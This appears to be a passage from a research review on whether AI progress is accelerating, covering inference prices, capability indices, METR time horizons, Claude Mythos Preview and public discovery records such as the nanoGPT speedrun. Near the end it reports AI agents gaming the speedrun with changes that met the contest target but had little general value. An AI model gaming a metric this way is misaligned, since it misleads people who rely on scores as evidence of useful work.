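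The hardware adjustment is also uncertain. The team relies on an Epoch AI analysis titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, but a 30 percent improvement in performance per dollar lowers costs by only 23 percent. Using 23 percent would raise the result on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5.

A larger correction may be needed in the other direction. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than a chip's arithmetic speed suggests. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, a ratio of about 1.8. If each dollar spent on chips had brought the same extra benefit in the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, their figure of 3.2 would fall to about 1.8. Li's figures cover a later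 year and do not account for the price of chips, so this only roughly indicates how much the adjustment could matter.

Gundlach and colleagues also cite an experimental study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold efficiency gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. They consider this similar to their own result, but a 3.1-fold gain over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year.

Open models do not entirely remove the problem of profit. The Chinese company DeepSeek, one of the cheapest sellers of its own open models, once reported a theoretical profit of 545 percent over its running costs. Even a large markup would affect the price trend only if it changed. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Sevilla estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which could raise markups and hide gains in efficiency. Nils Lehr, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article,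 raised the opposite possibility, that prices have fallen partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

### Cheaper copies and better models

Steven Byrnes accepts the threefold figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* but attributes most of it to distillation from ever better large models. If he is right, the price trend depends on frontier progress and would fade some time after that progress stopped.

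If every laboratory stopped training stronger models tomorrow, engineers could still distil the existing ones and improve the serving software, so the price of today's abilities would keep falling for a while with no progress at the frontier. Conversely, a breakthrough that produced a much more capable but very expensive model would advance the frontier without immediately making any existing ability cheaper.

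Measuring how quickly others imitate the leading models has the same limitation. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. That gap could stay at a year whether the leading models were improving quickly or slowly.

In data from Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Both can happen because higher scores require larger models and longer reasoning. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but setting a new record takes a hundred times as many tokens as the last one, the new record costs ten times as much.

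The team also estimated how much slower scores would have risen if the cost of running the test had stayed constant. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant lowered the estimated yearly rise in logit(score) from 1.30 to 0.68 among models that passed their filter. At the lower rate, a score of 50 percent would rise to 66 percent after a year instead of 79 percent. About half of the apparent progress was therefore associated with more expensive inference. The reduction was smaller on AIME (2.6 to 2.2) and SWE-bench Verified (1.10 to 0.89). Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for price made no difference, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of cost.

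### How many researchers the chips can run

Price data are most useful for estimating the size of the automated workforce. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100,000 AI researchers of a given ability. If inference efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, the same chips can run 320,000 a year later. The 13-fold price trend would give 1.3 million, but part of that trend comes from better chips and lower markups, neither of which would increase the number of researchers the laboratory's existing chips can run.

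The starting number of agents depends heavily on which model they run on. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. Agents on cheaper models are useful for research only if they can do the tasks it requires.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises economic models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Neither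 can sustain an explosion alone, because gains in efficiency are eventually limited by the tasks that only people can do, and gains in capability spread the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI researchers.

A benchmark question is also a poor proxy for a day of research. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the price of finished work includes failed attempts, checking, and a person to approve the result, and expected that price to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be limited by how well a laboratory can divide up their work and combine the results.

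Price data can still help estimate r, the returns to research effort, for the efficiency part of the loop. Tadepalli divides the logarithmic growth rate of inference efficiency by that of research labour. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so r is above 1 only if efficiency grows faster than that. The 3.2-fold estimate from GPQA Diamond gives an r of about 1.3 (ln 3.2 / ln 2.4). The ends of its 90 percent interval give about 0.5 and 2.2, and the 1.8-fold figure from the larger hardware correction gives about 0.7.

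The price estimate rests on few models and a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency, although training efficiency is not the quantity the model requires. The combined rate is 2.5-fold a year, which puts r at 1.07. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

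## Capability indices and the question of acceleration

Training compute and prices measure the resources developers need to reach a fixed level of ability. To find out whether the best models are improving faster than before, researchers need to measure the models' ability over several years. Single benchmarks tend to saturate too soon, within one to three years according to Epoch AI, as the leading models approach full marks. A capability index lasts longer because it can use harder benchmarks once models saturate the easier ones.

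### From many scores to one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats models like pupils who have sat different exam papers. A pupil with 60 percent on a hard paper may be abler than one with 90 percent on an easy paper, and the pupils who sat both papers show how much harder one is than the other. In the Rosetta Stone study, which developed the method, Ho and colleagues describe every result with the formula

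score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 100 percent. If α is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and a model one unit abler scores 73 percent.

A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks for the public index. The formula contains neither dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

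The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same method with different data. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

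Both indices assume that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. An index with more programming tests would therefore rank Claude higher. The weighting can also change for trivial reasons, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence.

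### Task length as a measure

METR measures time horizons by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recording how often each model succeeds at the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve of each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 percent.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent success and one hour at 80 percent.

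METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In 2026 it revised the test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, gives a doubling time on the revised test of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. The first implies 8-fold growth a year and the second 16-fold, so starting the trend a year later doubles the estimated annual growth factor.

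The estimates for individual models are also uncertain. Todd notes that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for the 50 percent horizon, but well within its confidence interval, and on or slightly below the trend for the 80 percent horizon. Readers of the forum post pointed out that the two trends used to move together, and that the 80 percent horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier pace after OpenAI's o3. One reader said some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50 percent estimates. The longest task in the test takes people about 30 hours, so any horizon longer than that is an extrapolation.

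### Twice as fast on which scale?

Suppose the best models have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours at six-month intervals.

| Months since start | Horizon | Hours gained | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – |
| 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 hours | 4 | 1 |

Progress measured in hours doubles in speed every six months, but the same progress is steady when measured in doublings, as on a logarithmic scale. Which description is right depends on whether going from 4 hours to 8 is a bigger step than going from 1 to 2, and more data would not settle that.

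A capability index contains the same choice, less obviously. On a benchmark with α equal to 1, the formula treats the steps from 50 to 73 percent, 73 to 88 and 88 to 95 as equal gains in ability. A different S-shaped curve would space these scores differently on the ability scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, another forum post, compares the ECI to IQ: the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, although both are 15 points.

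There is some reason to prefer the index's scale for this purpose, because within each Llama family the index rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Equal steps on the index therefore correspond to multiplying effective compute by roughly the same factor. The correspondence is loose, because the slope varies from 0.12 to 0.20 across families.

On this scale, "twice as fast" is a demanding standard. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), and that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the index. By their formula, gaining 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, and doubling that gain to 1.1 units would multiply it by about 58 (7.6 × 7.6).

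By the study's central estimate, better software accounted for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units and more compute for the rest. If compute kept growing at the same rate, software's contribution would have to nearly triple, from 0.3 to 0.85 units a year, to double the total.

### How an index can bend by itself

Scores near the top of a benchmark measure ability poorly. With α equal to 1, a rise from 50 to 51 percent corresponds to 0.04 units of ability, but a rise from 98 to 99 percent corresponds to 0.70 units, about 18 times as much. A few faulty questions can therefore affect the estimates more than real differences between models do. Harder benchmarks solve this problem only after models begin to score well on them. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates a new benchmark's difficulty until then.

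Developers also train models for the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks. The forum post on the y-axis suggests that this could create the same false acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the acceleration is real. Higher scores may also overstate gains in useful work. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

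Ho and colleagues tested how well their index could detect acceleration. They simulated scores for imaginary models, fitted a line that could change slope once, and counted an acceleration if the later slope was at least a chosen multiple of the earlier one. When simulated progress doubled in speed, they usually detected it within two or three months. But they also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, when there was none. On the real data, the fitted slope changed in April 2024, rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of their twofold threshold.

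### Epoch AI's test of four metrics

A line that is allowed to bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore evaluated curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It tested eight curves on each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

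Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured its error over the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process. To guard against quirks in the data, it prepared each dataset in four ways. One way was to fill in daily values between record-setting models, because a company that released models more often might otherwise seem to progress faster. It also checked whether leaving out one data point, or one short stretch of the daily data, changed which curve did best.

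Progress had accelerated on three of the four metrics since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted those three best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump, which Ho and Berg had tried to measure in training compute, and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The timing doesn't identify the cause precisely, because companies also increased reinforcement learning and the computation used for each answer at about the same time.

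WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and companies had not focused their recent training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change. The other three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They also overlap, since the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks. Epoch AI's analysis gives good evidence that progress sped up on checkable tasks in 2024, but much weaker evidence that it sped up generally.

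It also can't show whether the acceleration is continuing, because several steadily steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. The two lines would mean that AI progress sped up once, while a steepening curve would mean that the pace is still rising, as the strongest version of the explosion claim requires. More AI models would have to appear before the data could distinguish between them.

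### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model also seemed to depart from the AECI trend. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it, or less than a month of progress.

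Anthropic had also compared the slope of the trend before and after a breakpoint, and found that progress had accelerated by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models marked the breakpoint. The highest figure puts the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the later slope depends on just two models. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3.

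Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and its score had large error bars. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, but it found the change in slope relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models.

One possible explanation is an unusually large training run. Todd notes that Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. By a rough calculation, extra compute could account for the whole jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the public scale and about 0.84 units apart in the Rosetta Stone study, so a unit is worth about 24 points. With the study's average slope for compute, 5.8 points would take about 4.3 times as much training compute as the trend implied. The slopes for the separate Llama families give 3.4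 to 7.6 times. The calculation assumes that AECI points are about the same size as ECI points. The high price could also reflect a high profit margin rather than a larger model.

Opus 4.7 offers some support for this explanation. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi treats the model's position on the old trend line as evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. If better research methods had caused the jump, they should also have helped a smaller model released at the same time. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had disclosed how it trained both models, because some new methods may help only very large models, and Opus 4.7 may have learned from Mythos Preview's outputs.

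Later models help show whether the jump was the start of a faster trend. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview and was above the historical line by a similar amount. If the gap was the same in June as in April, progress between the two models had returned to the old rate. Anthropic concluded that capability was rising at a roughly constant rate and "not further accelerating". But two models released about two months apart are weak evidence for a rate of progress. METR also later estimated that growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

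The AECI trend also leaves out models that don't set a record. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came after Mythos Preview but scored lower, so neither affected the measured slope. Anthropic put Opus 4.8 at 155.5 points, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same 11 tests. The rule makes sense because a company may release a weaker model that is cheaper. But after one exceptionally large model, the trend can go months without new data.

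The remaining explanation is that AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic rejected this, mainly because the staff responsible for the gains it could identify said in interviews that AI had given them little help. Mythos Preview's reported major research contributions also turned out to be smaller when the company followed up on the early reports. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic kept the details of the human advances confidential, although it shared more with outside reviewers. The withheld evidence matters more because Anthropic was judging whether it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

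Anthropic's point about timing doesn't depend on confidential evidence. Any AI contribution to developing Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so its score can't show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. Any such effect would appear in the scores of later models.

### Todd's open case and Naam's sceptical one

In spring 2026, Todd thought an acceleration might be starting but that it was too early to tell. Todd considered four explanations for the jump. The two most likely, in Todd's view, were that it was a fluke or that it resulted from an unusually large training run. The other two were that models were learning general skills for long tasks, and that AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd doubted the last explanation because staff estimates of their own productivity gains implied less than a doubling of overall progress, and Todd thought even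 those estimates were too high.

Growth in models' time horizons could accelerate as models learn general skills, even if the pace of research doesn't change. A model that can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks might soon manage several months. A commenter was sceptical, noting that a junior programmer who can finish a task lasting several weeks can't necessarily run a project lasting years.

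Todd also reported that outsiders had placed Mythos Preview on trend for the public ECI, while Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. Another commenter pointed out that both results used Anthropic's scores. The public ECI result came from a chart by the writer Ramez Naam, who had converted AECI scores to compare Claude with OpenAI's and Google's models. Todd noted that Anthropic had previously trailed on the ECI, so its model could be far above the company's own trend while only catching up with the industry's.

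Company revenue, another of Todd's indicators, shows how a total can accelerate when none of its parts do. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Over the longer run, OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster company becomes a larger share of the total. An index of the best models from any company could accelerate for the same reason when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

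Todd planned to watch whether the next one or two major models were also above trend, whether Mythos reached a horizon of about six hours at 80 percent success, and whether chip rental prices kept rising. Those prices had risen 30 percent in four months after years of decline, as one would expect if AI workers were becoming more valuable faster than companies could add chips. Todd also thought that the existing trend would probably lead to an intelligence explosion in three to four years without acceleration, and that acceleration could shorten that to one or two.

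By contrast, Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September, sees no signs of runaway acceleration. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to stay extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says that better data are needed.

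The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 doesn't refute this. A one-time increase in pace, driven by a new kind of training and growing budgets, is compatible with a weak feedback loop. Todd's and Naam's forecasts are both consistent with the same steep rise in the index, because they differ over what would happen if AI replaced the researchers while the supply of chips stopped growing.

Naam also suggests that better AI may be needed to maintain the current pace, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If so, a steady trend would not show that AI contributes little to research. Suppose the index's growth would have slowed from 14 points a year to 10 without AI assistance, but assistance kept it at 14. AI assistance would be making progress 1.4 times as fast as without it, but the index would still rise in a straight line.

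## Public records of discoveries and optimisation contests

Public records track discoveries themselves, whereas a capability index rises when models do better on tests, even if no one has used them to find anything new. Software projects publish the security flaws that people report to them, mathematicians keep lists of open problems, and hobbyists compete to train a small model in the least time. The contests are useful evidence because the rules fix the hardware and the target, and someone checks each entry before it joins the record. If AI has sped up the work, the trend in these records should steepen, even if contributors never mention using AI.

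In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR gathered all the series of this kind they could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. They saw a sharp acceleration in software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in seven series on optimisation. A selection of their data shows the contrast:

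| Series | Record up to mid-2026 | Part credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025, 36 by late June 2026 | 15 of the 36 |
| Flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025, 39 by early August 2026 | At least 18 of the 39 |
| Ben Green's 100 open problems in mathematics | Just under 2 solved a year, 2019–2025 | Two full or partial solutions in 2026 |
| nanoGPT, training a small language model | About 700 times faster since 2019 | Five records |
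| CIFAR-10, training an image classifier | Latest record about 23% faster than the last | That record |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One small speed improvement |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%, 2022–2025 | None |

The count of vulnerabilities overstates the growth in serious ones. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of catalogued flaws grew 45 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew 10 percent. Exploitation can lag discovery by years, so that gap may narrow.

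Some of the flat series are more informative than others. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a large sample of Wikipedia, had seen no new record since October 2023, and Gurobi publishes only one figure a year, so neither could have shown a change in the rate of progress within a few months. Stockfish is more informative because a third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Its yearly gain has stayed near 50 Elo points, which means that each year's version should take about 57 percent of the points in a match against the previous year's. But contributors had credited a language model with only one change, so the steady gain may mostly reflect how few people had tried using one.

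### The nanoGPT speedrun

NanoGPT is the closest of the seven to the work of an AI laboratory. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its error at predicting unseen web text falls to 3.28, roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-2. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. The 700-fold figure starts from GPT-2's original training in 2019 and includes faster arithmetic on the same chips. Measured only by training operations, the gain is about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, close to what Patel and Han measured in their experiments.

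METR (2026), in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, classified the first 77 records, which cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Contestants sped up training by a factor of 6.7 with ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 with ideas they adapted, and 1.6 with ideas they invented. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later records. That one was the Muon optimizer, which companies later used in much larger models. Much of the early speed-up therefore came from catching up with published research, and a trend fitted to all the records would mix that with new discovery.

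Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One agent found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four contributions deep, but they looked much like a random sample of recent human ones. The teams didn't disclose how many attempts had failed or how much computing power the agents had used. In a list of records compiled by the contestant Herman Brunborg, the four changes each cut the time by 0.5 to 1.3 percent, and together by less than 4 percent. Cunningham and Rush add that some of the steady progress since late 2025 may have come from unreported AI use.

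In July, METR (2026) estimated that a 1 percent improvement in the contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with two prolific contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then ran six AI models as agents, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

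GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If a 1 percent improvement costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR tested agents working alone, so the results don't measure how much a person with an agent could do.

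The same data give a rough estimate of r, the returns to research effort, but the estimate depends heavily on what counts as effort. By METR's figures, labour on the contest had cost about $50,000 by early 2025 and $250,000 by April 2026. As cumulative effort grew fivefold, the training time fell by 57 percent, a 2.3-fold speed-up, which gives an r of about 0.5. But contestants also drew on published research, whose cost METR did not count. If that research had cost another $250,000 before 2025, cumulative effort would have grown by only two-thirds and r would be about 1.7. METR found that each 1 percent reduction in training time took about the same labour at 1.5 minutes as at 3 minutes. That would mean improvements were not getting harder to find, though METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range.

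### What changed after August

Between January 2025 and March 2026, the nanoGPT record fell from 214 seconds to 86, a 2.5-fold speed-up in 14 months. By late October it was 39.9 seconds, another 2.1-fold speed-up in about seven months. A single submission that combined several changes produced more than half of that gain. Then Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, announced a time of 6.7 seconds, a roughly 6-fold speed-up that was larger than all the previous speed-ups since January 2025 combined.

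Brunborg's method takes advantage of repetition in text. While the main chips train the model, the computer's previously mostly idle ordinary processors build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence of words. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appeared only a few times in the table's 37 billion tokens, the error fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, although most of the overall benefit came from ordinary phrases.

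The contest measures elapsed time, so work on idle processors doesn't count against an entry. A 6.7-second run can't show whether the table also saves anything on a large model already trained on far more text, which is what a laboratory would care about. The record does show that a smooth trend can be a bad predictor of the next step. At METR's price of $2,500 per 1 percent, a sixfold speed-up should have taken about $450,000 of labour, more than METR's estimate for the whole contest up to April.

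The matrix-multiplication exponent, another of the seven series, moved just as abruptly. It describes how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two large grids of numbers must grow with their size. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best proved upper bound by a total of 0.0024, to 2.371339 in 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's proof that lowered the bound to 9/4 (2.25), a drop about 50 times as large. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon followed, explaining the result for other researchers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a second OpenAI proof, released in November and partly machine-checked, that no method can do better than 9/4, which ended the series within two months of the jump.

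This result does not make training a model cheaper, even though training consists largely of multiplying matrices. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, so a method with a better exponent can still be slower at every size anyone uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas.

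Mathematics as a whole has changed more than either series. In August, Cunningham and Rush identified only three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026, one of them only partly, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the six months to early December. The previous record for a whole year was four. The best known of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI was not simply good at finding counterexamples.

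### Why mathematics pulled ahead

One possible explanation is the effort needed to check a result. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. For one OpenAI result about the Riemann zeta function, the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a mismatch is unlikely. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

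No such certificate exists for a training improvement. Run times and errors vary by chance, so METR ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times to establish gains of about 1 percent. This was practical because each run took less than two minutes. For the largest models, METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing power before it can accurately measure how well a new pre-training method performs. Small tests cost less, but some gains vanish at larger scale. An automated AI researcher with a fixed stock of chips may therefore have to limit how many tests it runs, whereas an automated mathematician can quickly learn whether an idea worked.

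But the time needed to check results can't explain why neither contest showed a clear change of slope in August, since a CIFAR-10 run takes about two seconds and a nanoGPT run took under two minutes. Checking time is a better explanation of what might slow down a laboratory than of the difference between the public series.

Spending differs much more. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of credits for using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities, about 400 times METR's estimate of the cost of all the labour that went into nanoGPT. Leech and colleagues put the cost of each of OpenAI's mathematical results at very roughly $100 to $1,000. Their estimate excludes failed attempts, and OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. If every attempt cost that much, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem in the release.

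Larger budgets would probably improve contest results, but with diminishing returns. In METR's runs, the newer agents gained roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, so a budget 100 times as large would add fewer than seven such gains. Earlier in the year, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described a larger effort on a version of the contest in which competitors may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. Two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using around 14,000 chip-hours, and cut the number of training steps by 2 percent, from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930.

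That lead did not last. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models. The best model reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7 percent of the gap to the human record. The published percentages imply that the record was then about 2,600 steps.

Difficulty is harder to test. Brunborg's record shows that a very large improvement to nanoGPT was still available after contestants' earlier work. The agents seem to have tried the wrong kinds of changes. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's experiment, and most just rearranged a few settings.

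The number of problems also matters. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9 percent of the problems it attempted, a rate that would yield about 360 results from 4,000 problems. If it had the same chance of success in each of seven contests, it would fail in all of them about half the time. AI could therefore be equally good at mathematics and optimisation contests and still transform the mathematical record first. This comparison is crude, since contests allow small improvements that conjectures usually don't.

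AI laboratories could be making faster progress than public records show, because they have commercial reasons to keep training methods secret, while publishing theorems brings them good publicity. The few gains they have announced are modest. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which reduced total training time by 1 percent. OpenAI said that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

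Contestants in public contests want their improvements seen, so secrecy doesn't directly explain the flat trend there. It may contribute indirectly, because companies can withhold their best tools from contestants. Cunningham and Rush note that Anthropic limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 would help develop frontier language models.

### When experts grade the work

Unlike a contest, much research has no score, and even a good score can reward the wrong thing. METR asked the maintainer of the nanoGPT contest to review the work of its two best agents. The maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50 percent of that from GPT-5.5.

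Some of the rejected changes saved time in the contest but would be of little use to someone training a different model. One agent stopped training at the first check where the error reached the target, and another froze part of the model once the error was within 0.001 of the target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5 for redesigning how text reaches the chips, an improvement it found by measuring how long each part of a training step took.

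The same gap exists in ordinary programming, where AI-written code can pass SWE-bench Verified's tests without satisfying a project's maintainers. METR warns against treating benchmark scores as a direct measure of usefulness, but adds that better prompting or human feedback might improve the code.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

A count treats every entry as equal. Epoch AI sorts its collection of open problems into tiers of significance, and had to rely on mathematicians' opinions to do so (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). The nanoGPT list instead gives an exact percentage for every entry. One record in October outweighed dozens before it, so counting records would have missed the largest change in the contest's recent history.

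The dates are often unreliable too. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems posed by Paul Erdős, changed the status of 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. But Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone updating the list. AI can speed up the search for forgotten solutions as well as the discovery of new ones, and both look the same on the chart. OpenAI's 372 results all appeared on the day in October when the company released them, not when the model found them.

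Counts of published work can miss a change. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined about 70,000 papers and found no jump in the number of theorems per paper after ChatGPT's release. Established authors had their names on more papers, but mostly because teams had grown, and the increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Results in mathematics looked very different a few months later, but the measure had also changed, from the number of theorems to the importance of the problems solved.

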